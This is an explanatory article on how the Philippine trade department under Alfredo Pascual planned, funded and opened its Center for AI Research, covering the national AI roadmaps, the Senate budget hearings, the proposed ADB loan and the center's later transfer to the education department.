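# Alfredo Pascual and the Philippine Center for AI Research

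## Background: Pascual, the trade department and the two AI roadmaps

The Center for AI Research (CAIR) is a Philippine government research center. Alfredo Pascual, who headed the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) from 2022 to 2024, promoted it as a way to bring artificial intelligence into local companies, especially smaller ones. DTI had proposed a national AI research center in May 2021, under his predecessor, Ramon Lopez. Pascual spent two years looking for a site and funding before he opened CAIR on 3 July 2024, and he left office a month later. The center moved to the Department of Education in early 2025, and the science department opened its own national AI center in February 2026.

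### Pascual's career

Pascual came to the trade department from banking and university administration. According to his official biography, DTI's *About the Secretary*, he taught finance in the 1980s at the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a business school in Manila. He worked for the Asian Development Bank (ADB), a Manila-based development lender, from 1989 to 2008. From 2011 to 2017, he was president of the University of the Philippines (UP), the state university system. His degrees are in chemistry and business administration.

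Two of these posts gave him experience relevant to the AI center. At the ADB he worked on infrastructure and financial-sector projects, including finance for small firms and partnerships between governments and private investors. At UP he set out to turn a teaching-heavy system into a research-intensive one and raised money for new laboratories, including the Philippine Genome Center complex. His former employers were also later connected to the center. Two AIM data scientists drafted the roadmap that first proposed it, the ADB supported the 2024 update, and the center's permanent home was to be on UP's Diliman campus.

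President-elect Ferdinand Marcos Jr. named Pascual trade secretary on 26 May 2022, according to Rappler's *President-elect Ferdinand Marcos Jr. picks development banker*, and he took office on 30 June. The president's communications office announced his resignation on 31 July 2024, and it took effect on 2 August. Esguerra (2024) reported for the state news agency in *Pascual resigns as Trade chief* that Pascual wanted to return to the private sector and spend more time with his family. Marcos said Pascual's focus on micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) had been "absolutely correct". Cristina Roque, who had run the department's MSME group (Gita-Carlos, 2024), replaced him, at first in an acting capacity. Her five-point plan for the department included "AI & digitalization", according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Department of Trade & Industry Secretary Alfredo Pascual Resigns*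 (2024).

### Who does what, and who pays

DTI advises the president on trade, investment and industry, and it runs support programs for small firms. The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) is the main government funder of research and does much of it in its own institutes. The Department of Education (DepEd) runs the public schools. An AI research center that serves companies could plausibly sit in either DTI or DOST, and this later became a problem.

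A department must go through the budget process to create a center like this. Early each year, agencies begin drafting their proposals for the following year and send them to the Department of Budget and Management. That department cuts the requests down and combines them into the National Expenditure Program, the spending plan that the president submits to Congress. The House of Representatives considers the plan first, then the Senate. Committees in both chambers question the agencies, and a joint committee settles the differences between the two versions. The president then signs the budget into law and can veto single items.

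An agency whose project is missing from the National Expenditure Program can still ask Congress to add it, but the project is less likely to get funded. The constitution bars Congress from raising appropriations above what the president recommended, so legislators who want to add something generally have to take the money from something else. The 2023 program, which agencies had already been drafting for months when Pascual arrived, had no money for the center. Neither did the 2024 program, the first he could shape from the start.

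### The 2021 roadmap

Lopez launched DTI's *National AI Strategy Roadmap* (2021) on 5 May 2021. The document uses "AI" to mean narrow systems that do one kind of task, such as forecasting sales or spotting a machine about to fail. The case for a national strategy rested on both the economic gains AI could bring and the threat it posed to jobs. The consultancy Kearney had estimated that AI could lift Philippine GDP by 12 percent, or $92 billion, by 2030. McKinsey had estimated that machines could take over 48 percent of what Philippine employees do, the equivalent of 18.2 million jobs. The country's investment in AI was less than one US cent per person in 2019, compared with 2 cents in Vietnam and 37 in Thailand.

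DTI gave five reasons why Philippine firms were slow to adopt AI. Many did not understand what AI and data science were. They had few local examples to learn from, and foreign ones seemed far-fetched. They lacked computing equipment and skilled people, had no strategy for using their data, and did not know what the law would allow. The shortage of resources was worst among MSMEs, which make up 99 percent of the country's enterprises.

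The remedy was a list of 42 "strategic tasks", each assigned to one or more agencies. The tasks fall under seven "strategic imperatives", which are grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Strategic imperatives | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Digitization and infrastructure | Build a robust network; improve access to data and the value drawn from it | 1–12 |
| Research and development | Push the boundaries of AI; accelerate innovation with AI | 13–27 |
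| Workforce development | Transform education and nurture AI talent; upskill and reskill workers | 28–39 |
| Regulation | Build an AI ecosystem "conscience" | 40–42 |

Although this was the trade department's (DTI's) roadmap, it names the science department (DOST) in more tasks, 33 compared with 26. It names DepEd in three, which cover data literacy in secondary schools, teacher training, and computing equipment for students and teachers. DepEd had no part in the research tasks, so it is a surprising final owner for the center.

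Two AIM data scientists, Erika Legara and Christopher Monterola, did the underlying work for the roadmap. In *AI Roadmap for the Philippines*, Legara writes that DTI brought them in to craft the strategy and help set up a task force for it. DTI's program for the online launch, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Roadmap* (2021), lists them both as presenting the roadmap. The roadmap describes the master's program in data science at AIM, their own institution, as a model of cooperation with industry. It values the program's student projects at $10 million for 2019 and $40 million for 2020, based on estimates from the program's own stakeholders. Legara later led CAIR.

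### N-CAIR, the center on paper

Task 27 was to "Build a National Center for AI Research" (N-CAIR). The proposed center would employ full-time research scientists and engineers to develop new algorithms, work on applied projects for companies and government, and help MSMEs use their own data. It would also run two shared facilities. The National Data Center would give universities, firms and agencies a single place to find public datasets and some private ones. The National Research Cloud would rent cheap computing power to academics and small firms that could not afford their own machines.

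In his launch speech, which DTI published the same day, Lopez compared the center to "a form of a shared office". Companies would use its staff and equipment instead of building their own AI laboratories. They might use it to keep farm produce from spoiling, predict when equipment would need maintenance, or tune factory processes. Consultancy work would help sustain the center. *Philippines plans to establish artificial intelligence research center* (Ibañez, 2021) lists the priorities Monterola gave for the first three to five years: farming and aquaculture, transport and cities, manufacturing, healthcare, and disaster management.

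Lopez and Monterola both described a center that private companies would lead, but the roadmap assigns it to five government bodies: DTI, DOST, the economic planning agency NEDA, the communications technology department, and the Commission on Higher Education. The roadmap also doesn't estimate the center's cost. Its funding chapter proposes an extra $0.8 billion a year (about 38.5 billion pesos) for research and development nationwide, which would have raised such spending from just under 0.2 percent of GDP to 0.4 percent, but it sets aside no share for N-CAIR. It was therefore unclear from the beginning who was supposed to pay for the center.

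Lopez wanted the private sector to run the center. In 2021 he told a Nordic business chamber that he hoped to incorporate it before the end of the year, according to The Philippine Star's *DTI eyes AI research center by year-end*. He thought that with companies in charge the center would be nimbler and could keep going "even if we are no longer here". It was reasonable to worry about that, since the administration had about a year left. The center was still a plan when the administration ended in June 2022. Pascual first tried to carry out the plan later that year through an agreement with UnionBank, a private bank, which kept the idea of a business partner.

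### The 2024 update

DTI released the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0) on 3 July 2024, at the event that opened CAIR. It revised the plan to account for generative AI, which produces text and images and had spread around the world since the first roadmap. The new version has 30 tasks instead of 42, according to *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with a summary supplied by the Philippine government's contact point. "Regulation" became "AI Governance and Ethics", and responsible governance joined the roadmap's main objectives.

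The seven imperatives that DTI (2024) listed at the launch are those of 2021, slightly reworded. They cover networks, data access, education, workforce skills, an ethical AI ecosystem, research at the frontier of AI, and innovation through its use. DTI also repeated four barriers from 2021: few use cases, too few people and too little equipment, trouble in forming data strategies, and uncertainty about regulation. It dropped a fifth, that firms did not understand what AI was. The OECD entry adds detail on the legal concerns, which now include intellectual property and deepfakes. The four remaining barriers had barely changed in three years, which suggests that the first roadmap had done little to remove them.

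The most ambitious target in NAISR 2.0 was for research spending. DTI put the country's gross spending on research and development at 0.30 percent of GDP and made it a priority to more than triple that share to 1 percent, the level it attributed to UNESCO. The 2021 roadmap had also used 1 percent as a benchmark, and cited experts who wanted 2 percent, but it proposed an increase only to 0.4 percent. Gross spending includes what companies and universities spend as well as the government, so DTI had little direct control over whether the country met the target. By April 2025, DOST (2025) was proposing its own National AI Strategy.

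### How central was the center?

DTI's web page on the 2021 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, calls the center's creation "central to this roadmap". The press release for the first launch, from DTI (2021), gave it slightly less emphasis, calling it "one of its main recommendations". In the same release, Rafaelita Aldaba, the undersecretary in charge of competitiveness and innovation, argued that N-CAIR would help attract AI research by companies like Google, Facebook and Amazon. DTI (2024) announced the new roadmap and the center together, and NEDA (2024) reported that the planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, stressed the "critical role" of both.

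Aldaba described the center differently between the two launches. In 2023, she told a Senate finance subcommittee that it was "just one of the recommendations" in the department's AI roadmap, as quoted in Malaya's *DTI seeks add’l budget for AI center* (2023).

By count, she was right. The center is one task of 42, and faster internet, teacher training and business regulation could all go ahead without it. The OECD entry on NAISR 2.0 likewise lists CAIR alongside data literacy, worker training and money for startups. But the count understates how much of the 2021 roadmap depended on the center. The National Data Center and the National Research Cloud, tasks 7 and 8, were both to become part of N-CAIR. DTI also wanted the center to bring researchers and AI startups together, and to host a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms could try out new business models under relaxed rules. A delay to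 the center, task 27, therefore left several other parts of the plan without the institution meant to house them. In the meantime, the roadmap proposed a government-funded program of hackathons, focus groups and short research projects to prepare for the center.

Just before making that remark, Aldaba told the senators that DTI could begin AI research without a building of its own, and she went on to describe a task force on AI governance that the department was forming. She seems to have been assuring them that the department was not idle while it waited. At the same hearing, DTI asked for an additional 200 million pesos for the center, which suggests that it did not consider the center minor.

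## The 2022 plan for a center on a bank's campus, and two years without funds

On 22 August 2022, less than two months after he took office, Pascual told a briefing for foreign chambers of commerce that CAIR would open on 9 September, according to *PH AI research center to open in September* (2022), a news story reprinted by the European Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines (ECCP). He said the center would promote the use of AI, which would make Philippine industries more competitive, prepare workers for future jobs and attract AI research by multinationals.

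The plan described CAIR as a partnership between government and business. Like N-CAIR in the 2021 roadmap, it would do joint research and consulting, and its staff would also create AI products and run data literacy programs. DTI expected it to work in five areas: precision farming (using data to decide how to treat each part of a field), smart manufacturing, healthcare services, smart cities, and "AI-powered business process outsourcing", meaning the call-center and back-office work that foreign companies send to the Philippines. The first four were close to the priorities Monterola had listed in 2021, but the plan added outsourcing and omitted disaster management.

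### The memorandum with UnionBank

UnionBank opened its Innovation Campus on 9 September in San Pedro, a city in Laguna province south of Manila. Marcos and Pascual led the ribbon cutting, according to the presidential broadcaster's record, RTVM's *City of San Pedro, Laguna* (2022). Marcos (2022), in *Speech by President Ferdinand Romualdez Marcos Jr. during the Inauguration*, talked mostly about digital banking and digital government. He mentioned AI once, in a list of skills the country needed, and did not mention the center. The Manila Times' *Public Square* (2022) described the campus as the future headquarters of UnionDigital Bank and listed several innovation centers that would share it, including UnionBank's own institute for data science and AI, but did not list CAIR.

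On the sidelines of the ceremony, DTI signed a memorandum of understanding with UnionBank and Global Learning Solutions (GLS), a training company. It covered CAIR and a second facility, the Industry 4.0 Pilot Factory, which would have demonstration laboratories for robotics and other kinds of factory automation. Daily Tribune's *DTI, UnionBank, GLS promote innovation, digitization* sets out what each party promised:

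- DTI would lead the cooperation and "champion" the creation of both facilities, together with other private partners.
- UnionBank would house both on its campus for free, provide "the necessary support" for setting them up and running them, and act as the main industry partner.
- GLS would train small and medium firms for free and supply experts for events.

The Daily Tribune's account and the nearly identical one in Manila Bulletin's *DTI, UnionBank, GLS to promote innovation, digital transformation* (2022) give no sum of money, number of staff or starting date. UnionBank's "necessary support" could have ranged from desks to salaries. A memorandum of this kind usually records intentions without committing anyone to spending. Pascual accurately called it "just the beginning of our efforts", since he had promised a center but so far had only an agreement to create one and a place to put it.

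### Two budgets without money for the center

DTI still needed people and equipment. It asked for 200 million pesos for each of 2023 and 2024, but the Department of Budget and Management left the request out of both years' National Expenditure Programs. Malaya reported that the money would pay for a building, salaries and "super computers". The press reports do not show how DTI meant to divide it.

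The refusals left the San Pedro space idle. Undersecretary Aldaba said in October 2023 that DTI could not "fully utilize" it without money to hire people and buy supercomputers. She gave no reason for the budget department's decisions, according to Inquirer's *DTI’s AI research hub still unfunded in 2024 nat’l budget, says exec* (2023). Cost alone seems an unlikely explanation, since 200 million pesos was about 2.5 percent of the 7.909 billion the executive proposed for DTI and its attached agencies in 2024. One guess is that the budget department regarded research as DOST's responsibility.

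### The Senate hearing of 3 October 2023

Aldaba made these remarks to a Senate finance subcommittee considering DTI's 2024 budget. The exchange began when Loren Legarda, the Senate president pro tempore, noticed the center among the department's unfunded programs. GMA News' *PH as AI 'center of excellence' among DTI's goals* has the fullest account.

"It's a physical center," Aldaba told her, and the goal was to make the Philippines "an AI center of excellence in the region". The building would house data scientists, researchers and engineers, who would do research for small firms, startups, large companies and multinationals. The center would also train people and develop new products and services.

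Legarda replied that the budget department must have had a reason for refusing the money. She also objected to DTI's plan to buy computers only after the building was finished. If the building took at least two years, research would not start until "2025 and beyond". By then, she argued, the country's Southeast Asian neighbors would be advanced in AI and the Philippines would have nothing. She wanted workshops, training and research to go ahead in the meantime. She did accept part of DTI's case. *DTI aims to strengthen programs using AI technology*, Manalastas's television report on the hearing, includes her remark that "of course we need the computers".

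Mark Villar, who chaired the subcommittee, backed Legarda. Malaya credits the estimate of at least two years to Villar, a former public works secretary. He also said that other countries were "very concerned" about what AI might mean for labor, and that the Philippines should learn how to use it to help its industries. That November, Manila Bulletin (2023) reported that Villar had filed a resolution asking the Senate to look into the use of AI across industries and to establish a framework for its fair use.

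Aldaba answered that DTI already ran "a lot of workshops and seminars" to make people aware of what AI could do, but that research needed staff and supercomputers. Reports of the hearing differ on whether research also needed a building. Malaya reported that it did not, while Jose, writing in Filipino for the news site Remate, reported Aldaba as saying that DTI lacked an adequate place to carry it out fully. Pascual told the senators that DTI had suggested a new building but might use other locations, including space from a private company. He added that the ADB had offered a large loan, which had led DTI to consider putting the center inside an "innovation hub".

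Legarda was right about the building. DTI had had free space for a year, and the center opened in 2024 in the department's own offices in Makati, according to the Philippine News Agency (2024). The supercomputers were not clearly essential at the start either, since researchers can rent computing power from commercial providers. The salaries were harder to do without, because workshops could not replace full-time researchers, and Legarda did not explain how DTI could do research without money to hire any. By asking for all three together, DTI probably made the center look further off and more expensive than it had to be.

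The center also had to compete for funds. At the same hearing, Pascual asked for 300 million pesos for consumer protection programs that he called "grossly unfunded", GMA News reported in a separate story. Villar had noticed the cut to those programs himself, according to *DTI's 2024 proposed budget set to proceed to Senate plenary* (Bacelonia, 2023). The subcommittee approved the 7.909 billion pesos that day and sent the budget to the full Senate. DTI's final 2024 budget included money for the center.

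A month after the hearing, the center was still only a proposal. At a press conference on 3 November, DTI presented it as one of the AI roadmap's "major recommendations", according to Manila Bulletin's *DTI to plug gaps in AI usage in PH* (2023). The description of its work had hardly changed since August 2022, except that the list of fields now included cybersecurity and "resilient technology".

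### Pascual's argument for the center

Pascual also told the senators why the government should pay for such a center. He had argued in 2022 that companies needed AI to compete. "The large companies can take care of themselves," he said at the hearing, because they were already hiring consultants, some from abroad, to apply AI to their problems. Small and medium firms "would need assistance", which the center would provide. He said the center "supports industry, not academic research", so its research had to be the applied kind that would help firms use AI in their operations.

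The economic case for this is reasonable, and it also underlies Lopez's "shared office." A small food processor cannot keep a data scientist busy all year, but a center that serves hundreds of such firms can spread the cost among them.

It is less clear that small firms needed research most, given the barriers listed in the 2021 roadmap. A firm that keeps its sales records on paper would probably get more from basic software and training than from a new algorithm. The planned data literacy programs and the free training GLS had promised would have helped with this and did not require a supercomputer.

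The center was also meant to serve more customers than Pascual's argument covered. Aldaba's list included large companies and multinationals, and the 2022 plan was partly intended to attract foreign firms' AI research. Pascual later said he expected research contracts with companies to make the center "self-sustaining", according to ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research*. Small firms are the least able to pay for research, so a center that depended on contracts would be under pressure to work for the large companies that, by Pascual's account, needed it least.

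### The Singapore model

Pascual said DTI had modeled the center on A*STAR, Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research. The choice made sense for a trade secretary because the agency belongs to Singapore's trade ministry, as the Singapore Government Directory's *Agency for Science, Technology and Research* shows. Singapore law allows it to set up research institutes, fund scholarships and do contract research and consultancy, according to Singapore Statutes Online.

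The agency does give small firms the kind of help Pascual had in mind. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2025) told parliament that over five years the agency had carried out more than 2,400 projects with 925 local companies. It had also lent 177 of them more than 300 researchers and engineers, to supply skills the firms might not be able to build themselves. Within three years of starting, firms in the lending program had on average 44 percent higher revenue and 22 percent more employees than firms that had not taken part. The ministry did not say how it chose the comparison firms, and ambitious companies may be more likely to join, so the program may account for only part of the gap. Still, this lending of researchers to existing companies is the closest match to Pascual's argument.

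A*STAR was too large for the comparison to work. In March 2022 it had a community of more than 5,800 people, with institutes in fields from genetics to microelectronics, and it managed Singapore's national supercomputing center. DTI was asking for 200 million pesos and had no researchers in place. A*STAR's center of excellence in AI for manufacturing might have been a better comparison. It helps local manufacturers use AI, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development board.

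The Singapore agency's stated role is to bridge academia and industry, and it does a good deal of basic science, so "not academic research" does not describe it either. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2026) reported that the agency ranked 21st among the world's government institutions in the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading science journals, and that 28 percent of its publications were among the 10 percent most cited. Pascual wanted the help for industry without the academic side. That would be cheaper, but the Singapore agency's record does not show that it would work, because the two developed together there.

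### Jobs, ethics and risk

Pascual told the senators that, besides helping companies adopt AI, the center would study AI's effect on employment, including "which jobs will be affected", and deal with AI ethics.

In January 2023, Pascual told finance executives that automation would eliminate many jobs but that new, better ones would emerge, as Crismundo (2023) reported in *Upskilling necessary to avoid job shedding from automation*. He proposed training workers for roles that "complement the work of machines". That November, at an AI conference in Pasay City, he said, "AI does not replace; it empowers," according to DTI. But when the center launched in July 2024, ABS-CBN quoted him as saying, in a mix of Filipino and English, that AI would "definitely" have a disruptive effect and that the country needed the center to work out how to respond. He added that applying AI to farming or healthcare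 would still require human experts.

The question he wanted the center to study was a good one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, combined labor survey data with measures of how far AI could affect each occupation. It found that about a third of Philippine workers were highly exposed. For around 60 percent of those, AI was also likely to complement their work and could make them more productive. The other highly exposed workers, roughly one in eight of all workers, did not have the same prospect of gain. Business process outsourcing had the largest share of jobs at risk of displacement, and it was one of the five fields in which DTI had wanted the center to promote AI.

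Pascual does not appear to have given the center any research on AI safety, meaning whether AI systems behave as intended and stay under human control. Press reports of his remarks mention only employment and ethics. DTI's July 2024 description of the center's mission includes "responsible AI adoption", which concerns how people use the technology. When Aldaba told the senators that AI "can also be used to promote bad things", she proposed the task force on governance as the remedy, not research at the center. The Singapore agency, by contrast, includes AI safety in its basic research, according to EDB. DTI saw slow adoption as the main problem and planned the center to address it.

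## The center that opened in July 2024

Pascual opened CAIR at a hotel in Mandaluyong, Metro Manila, almost two years after the date he had first announced. The center had six staff, part of an office floor and a small budget. DTI's much bigger plans for it depended on a foreign loan and a new building on a university campus.

### Mission

The center's mission, according to DTI (2024), was to make the Philippines "a premier destination for AI-driven innovation and investments". It would develop AI for farming, city planning and disaster resilience, train full-time researchers, and encourage responsible AI use. ABS-CBN reported that Pascual also listed manufacturing, healthcare and outsourcing. Disaster work, absent from the 2022 plan, was included again.

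Pascual based his case to the Senate on small firms, but neither of DTI's two press releases on the launch mentions them. Aldaba said in May 2024 that CAIR was "not just" for MSMEs and would also work with large companies and multinationals, according to Manila Bulletin. Attracting investment is a normal job for a trade department, but a center meant to impress multinationals will choose different projects from one meant to help a food processor forecast its sales, and the mission statement gave CAIR no way to choose between them.

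Accounts of what the center would do first also differ. ABS-CBN reported that its initial research would help businesses cope with AI and its effects on employment, and that the center would also train workers. DTI said the center would start with healthcare and government services, then add agriculture in 2024. Any of these would have been a reasonable first project, but all of them together were a lot for a team of six.

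### Office and staff

DTI had leased a 1,000-square-meter floor in a Makati office building. CAIR shared it with some offices of Aldaba's group, work space for startups, and the Industry 4.0 Pilot Factory, which, like CAIR, had once been meant for UnionBank's campus. In May, DTI was still buying equipment and interviewing data scientists, and expected to start with six or seven of them.

Erika Legara, who had helped write the 2021 roadmap, led the team as chief AI and data officer, and Sebastian Ibañez was her deputy. DTI listed four data scientists under them: Jose Marie Antonio Minoza, Alvin Alon, Sebastian Felipe Bundoc and Christian Villarin.

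A team this size could build a few prototypes or advise a few companies in a year, but it could not lend hundreds of researchers to local firms the way A*STAR did.

### The Tatak Pinoy Act

DTI presented CAIR as a project under the mandate of Republic Act No. 11981, the *Tatak Pinoy (Proudly Filipino) Act*, which Marcos signed on 26 February 2024. The act, an industrial policy law, requires a multi-year strategy to help Philippine companies make more varied and sophisticated products, and it creates a council, chaired by the trade secretary, to write the strategy. The text of the act does not mention CAIR or artificial intelligence.

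The closest provision, in the act's part on infrastructure, requires the council to identify what the country needs, such as facilities for advanced research and innovation hubs that feature "advanced and emerging technology centers". An AI center fits that description well, but so would a biotechnology laboratory or a chip plant. The provision leaves the choice to the council's strategy, which was due to the president within eight months of the law taking effect, or by about mid-November 2024. CAIR therefore opened before the strategy was due.

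The plan for the center also predated the law. When Marcos signed the act, DTI said the law would "amplify" the department's existing efforts to establish CAIR, according to Philippine News Agency's *DTI lauds signing of ‘Tatak Pinoy’ law, to bolster industrialization*. By May the project was called the "Tatak Pinoy Center for Artificial Intelligence Research", which ABS-CBN's *Tatak Pinoy implementing rules signed* lists among the first projects under the law. The article also identifies Senator Sonny Angara as the law's author.

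Attaching the center to the act was sensible for DTI, which had twice failed to get money for it. The act gave the department a legal purpose to cite and a new source of funding, but it gave the center little protection. CAIR depended on executive decisions and would have been harder to move or close if Congress had created it by name. It moved from DTI to DepEd about seven months after it opened.

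### How much money CAIR had

Press reports from 2024 give three very different budgets for the center. ABS-CBN reported the largest, and the technology site NoypiGeeks repeated that figure but also gave the smallest.

| Amount in pesos | Origin of the figure | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 350.5 million | ABS-CBN, July 2024 | An addition to DTI's 2024 budget "to fund CAIR" |
| About 75 million out of 350 million | Aldaba, May 2024 | CAIR's share of the first year's Tatak Pinoy money |
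| 70 million | Pascual, July 2024 | CAIR's budget for its first two years |

The 350.5 million and Aldaba's 350 million are almost certainly the same money, which was for the whole Tatak Pinoy program. ABS-CBN's own story supports this reading, because in it Pascual says "part of the allocation" would pay for the center's initial operations, such as staff. CAIR's share was about a fifth of the total.

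The 2024 budget had money for the program even though the law was signed only in February 2024. The act charges its first-year costs to funds that agencies already had. Both chambers had passed the bill on 13 December 2023, so Congress knew the program was coming when it settled the budget. ABS-CBN's word "additional" suggests that legislators added the money themselves, since the executive's proposal had contained nothing for the center.

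The other two figures are harder to reconcile. They are close in size, but Aldaba was describing money for 2024 and Pascual a two-year budget. Neither official explained the difference in these reports, so any explanation would be a guess.

DTI may have planned to spread one year's allotment over two years. Rounding, or equipment DTI bought before the launch, could then account for the remaining 5 million pesos. DTI may also have cut the center's budget between May and July.

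Pascual's figure is equivalent to 35 million pesos a year, or roughly $600,000. That is 17.5 percent of the 200 million DTI had requested for each of 2023 and 2024. Even if CAIR had spent all of Aldaba's 75 million in one year, it would have had only 37.5 percent of the original annual request.

The 35 million pesos was still enough to start work. It came to about 5.8 million for each of six people, far more than a government data scientist earns, so the center could pay its staff and rent computing power, but it could not put up a building or buy a supercomputer. In effect, DTI did as Legarda had asked and began work without waiting for either.

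### Research for sale

Pascual told reporters at the launch that income from research contracts should start within the year, according to the Philippine News Agency (2024). He said CAIR would do two projects for the government and two for industry during the rest of the year. Aldaba expected CAIR to support itself within three years, NoypiGeeks reported.

The target was demanding but plausible. At four projects in half a year, or eight a year, each project would have to bring in about 4.4 million pesos ($75,000) to cover a budget of 35 million. A large bank or manufacturer could pay that for a useful forecasting system, but few small firms could. Pascual's evidence of demand was also about large customers. He cited a forecast by the market research firm International Data Corporation that the largest organizations in Asia and the Pacific would spend more than half of their technology budgets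 on AI in 2025.

The plan had two weaknesses. First, half of the promised projects were for the government, and fees from other agencies would have helped CAIR's accounts without saving taxpayers money. Second, the announced budget lasted two years but Aldaba's target was three, so DTI would have needed either faster sales or another year of subsidy.

The launch reports contain no client names, subjects or prices for the four projects. It is unclear whether CAIR signed a contract with a paying customer, or finished any of the four, before it moved to DepEd. Six months was a short time for a new team to find clients, agree on terms and deliver results, and Pascual, who had made the promise, left office after the first month.

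### Partners and prospects

The ADB was the center's most substantial partner at the launch. DTI credited it with supporting both CAIR and the new roadmap, but the press releases do not include the amount or form of its support for the center.

The relationship with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, was looser. DTI said CAIR "actively explores" the company's AI tools to improve public services. That describes a possible customer trying out a supplier's products and does not show that Amazon had committed money or staff. DTI was also "engaging with" AI Singapore, that country's national AI program, about research on problems common to Southeast Asian industries. In the same release, DTI called this a "collaboration" but mentioned no agreement or joint project.

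Most of the others named were only prospective partners. In May, Aldaba said DTI was trying to interest Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Siemens and Bosch, among others. She singled out Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI. She wanted such companies to do some of their own research at the center. But DTI had not yet chosen any private partners and was still writing the criteria for nominating them. Representatives of technology companies expressed support at the launch, but this did not commit them to anything.

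UnionBank and Global Learning Solutions, the partners from 2022, do not appear in either launch release. The 2022 agreement specified free space and free training. In 2024, DTI had a longer list of well-known companies but no published commitment from any of them.

### The National Innovation Gateway

Pascual said at the launch that CAIR would eventually move from its Makati office to a proposed National Innovation Gateway on UP's Diliman campus in Quezon City. He had presented an earlier version of the idea, a "DTI Innovation Gateway" in Manila, in October 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *DTI to establish a national innovation hub* (2023).

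Talavera reported in *DTI seeking $400 million loan for national innovation gateway* that the AI center would share the building with the pilot factory and an academy for small firms. The building would also have space for startups, investors and university researchers, and businesses could use government services there in one place. Aldaba added a "sandbox", which the AI center itself was to host under the 2021 roadmap.

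DTI hoped to pay for the building with an ADB loan of $200 million to $400 million. The loan would finance a program called PRISTINE, short for Promoting Research and Innovation to Strengthen Transformation of Industries and Enterprises. One part of the program would draw up plans for priority industries and support startups. Another would build the Gateway and regional hubs in fields such as renewable energy, agriculture and electric transport. The rest would improve DTI's ability to promote innovation and train people to run the new facilities.

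Manila Bulletin's *$200-$400-M ADB loan eyed for PH tech innovation* (2023) listed CAIR first among the things the loan would cover, but the center could have accounted for only a small part of it. At about 58 pesos to the dollar, $400 million was more than 300 times CAIR's two-year budget. NoypiGeeks gave the loan as 400 million pesos, but the other reports all give the amount in dollars.

Aldaba hoped to start construction in 2025 and said it would take months, as it had in Indonesia, Tabile reported for the newspaper BusinessWorld in November 2023. Villar had estimated at least two years. DTI still had to do a feasibility study, and Aldaba did not expect a loan agreement in the first half of 2024.

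### Four universities

In February 2024, Pascual said DTI was considering four universities as hosts for AI research centers under the ADB loan, according to Inquirer's *UP, MMSU among four innovation hubs groomed by gov't* (2024). He named UP in Quezon City and Mariano Marcos State University (MMSU) in Ilocos Norte, in the far north of Luzon. The third would be in Cagayan de Oro, in the south, and the fourth in either Cebu or Iloilo, in the central islands. The centers would help startups and introduce small firms to new factory technology.

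The list soon changed. *UPMin’s KIST Park to Benefit from DTI’s PRISTINE Project*, an undated University of the Philippines article, gives the four proposed participants as UP, MMSU, Batangas State University and the University of Science and Technology of Southern Philippines. Batangas, south of Manila, apparently took the place meant for Cebu or Iloilo.

The four sites probably would not all have had AI centers. When an ADB team visited UP's Mindanao campus in January 2024, researchers there presented pilot plants for lactic acid and food processing, medicinal products, and diagnostic kits, according to UP Mindanao's *UPMin presents lead projects to ADB team* (2024). The campus hoped to get about 650 million pesos from the loan for a building to house pilot plants and laboratories. The building would have cost more than nine times CAIR's two-year budget. Pascual told the Inquirer that the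 sites would "host our industry 4.0 factories", and the regional hubs in the loan program covered several technologies. The plan was most likely to have one main AI center at Diliman and hubs for other fields elsewhere.

### What became of the loan

The loan was not ready when CAIR opened. The Manila Times reported in July 2024 that DTI was still in talks with the ADB for $400 million, partly for the center. The university article said a review had to come before approval by the Investment Coordination Committee, the government body that vets large projects. UP Mindanao hoped for approval in the last quarter, apparently of 2024.

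After Pascual left office, ADB still listed PRISTINE as its Philippine project in this field in a September presentation, *Scaling Research and Innovation Eco-system* (2024). The acronym now stood for "Promoting Industrial Sustainability through Innovation and Entrepreneurship", which no longer included the word "research". The Philippine request was ambitious compared with a similar ADB project in the same presentation, which supports science parks at four universities in Indonesia. That project had $138.5 million from the bank, about a third of what DTI wanted.

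The loan is not listed among the bank's main commitments for 2025, which totaled $4.15 billion and included a railway, food vouchers and disaster resilience (ADB, 2026).

In March 2026, Pascual's successor, Cristina Roque, announced that DTI was working with the ADB on a project called ASCEND (Advancing Skills, Competitiveness and Enterprise-Driven Innovation). The proposed loan was $280 million, 30 percent below the top figure for PRISTINE. Roque tied it to a plan for semiconductor manufacturing in Southeast Asia, Cruz reported for BusinessWorld. The bank described ASCEND more broadly, as a project that would help selected state universities turn research into products that companies could sell, through better facilities, training, research grants and startup support, according to Context.ph's *ADB lines up $280M loan to spur Philippine innovation* (2026).

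ASCEND probably grew out of PRISTINE. In both projects, DTI and the ADB worked together to build research facilities at state universities and support startups. MMSU was part of both, and its assigned field under ASCEND, renewable energy, was one Pascual had listed for PRISTINE's regional hubs. The ADB said the new project "builds on previous ADB support" for factory automation and technology startups, but it did not name PRISTINE and could have meant other work, so the connection is an inference from the projects' similarities.

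ASCEND was still moving through the approval process in mid-2026. The development council for the Ilocos region endorsed MMSU's part on 17 June and sent it to the Investment Coordination Committee (Nicolas, *ASCEND Project gets nod from RDC-1 Full Council*). ADB and DTI representatives visited the university on 7 and 8 August to discuss finance, purchasing and equipment, and to inspect a building site near its agriculture college (Collado, *ADB, DTI hold consultation visit in MMSU for ASCEND Project*).

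The published descriptions of ASCEND mention neither an AI center nor the National Innovation Gateway. By then CAIR belonged to DepEd, so DTI no longer had its own AI center to house.

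## After Pascual: the move to the education department and a second national center

Pascual's center stayed in the trade department for about seven months. On 20 February 2025 it reopened at the Department of Education (DepEd) as the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR). In its launch statement, DepEd (2025) promised to "sustain, deepen, and expand" CAIR's work, but in schools. The center was now under Education Secretary Sonny Angara, who had written the Tatak Pinoy Act as a senator.

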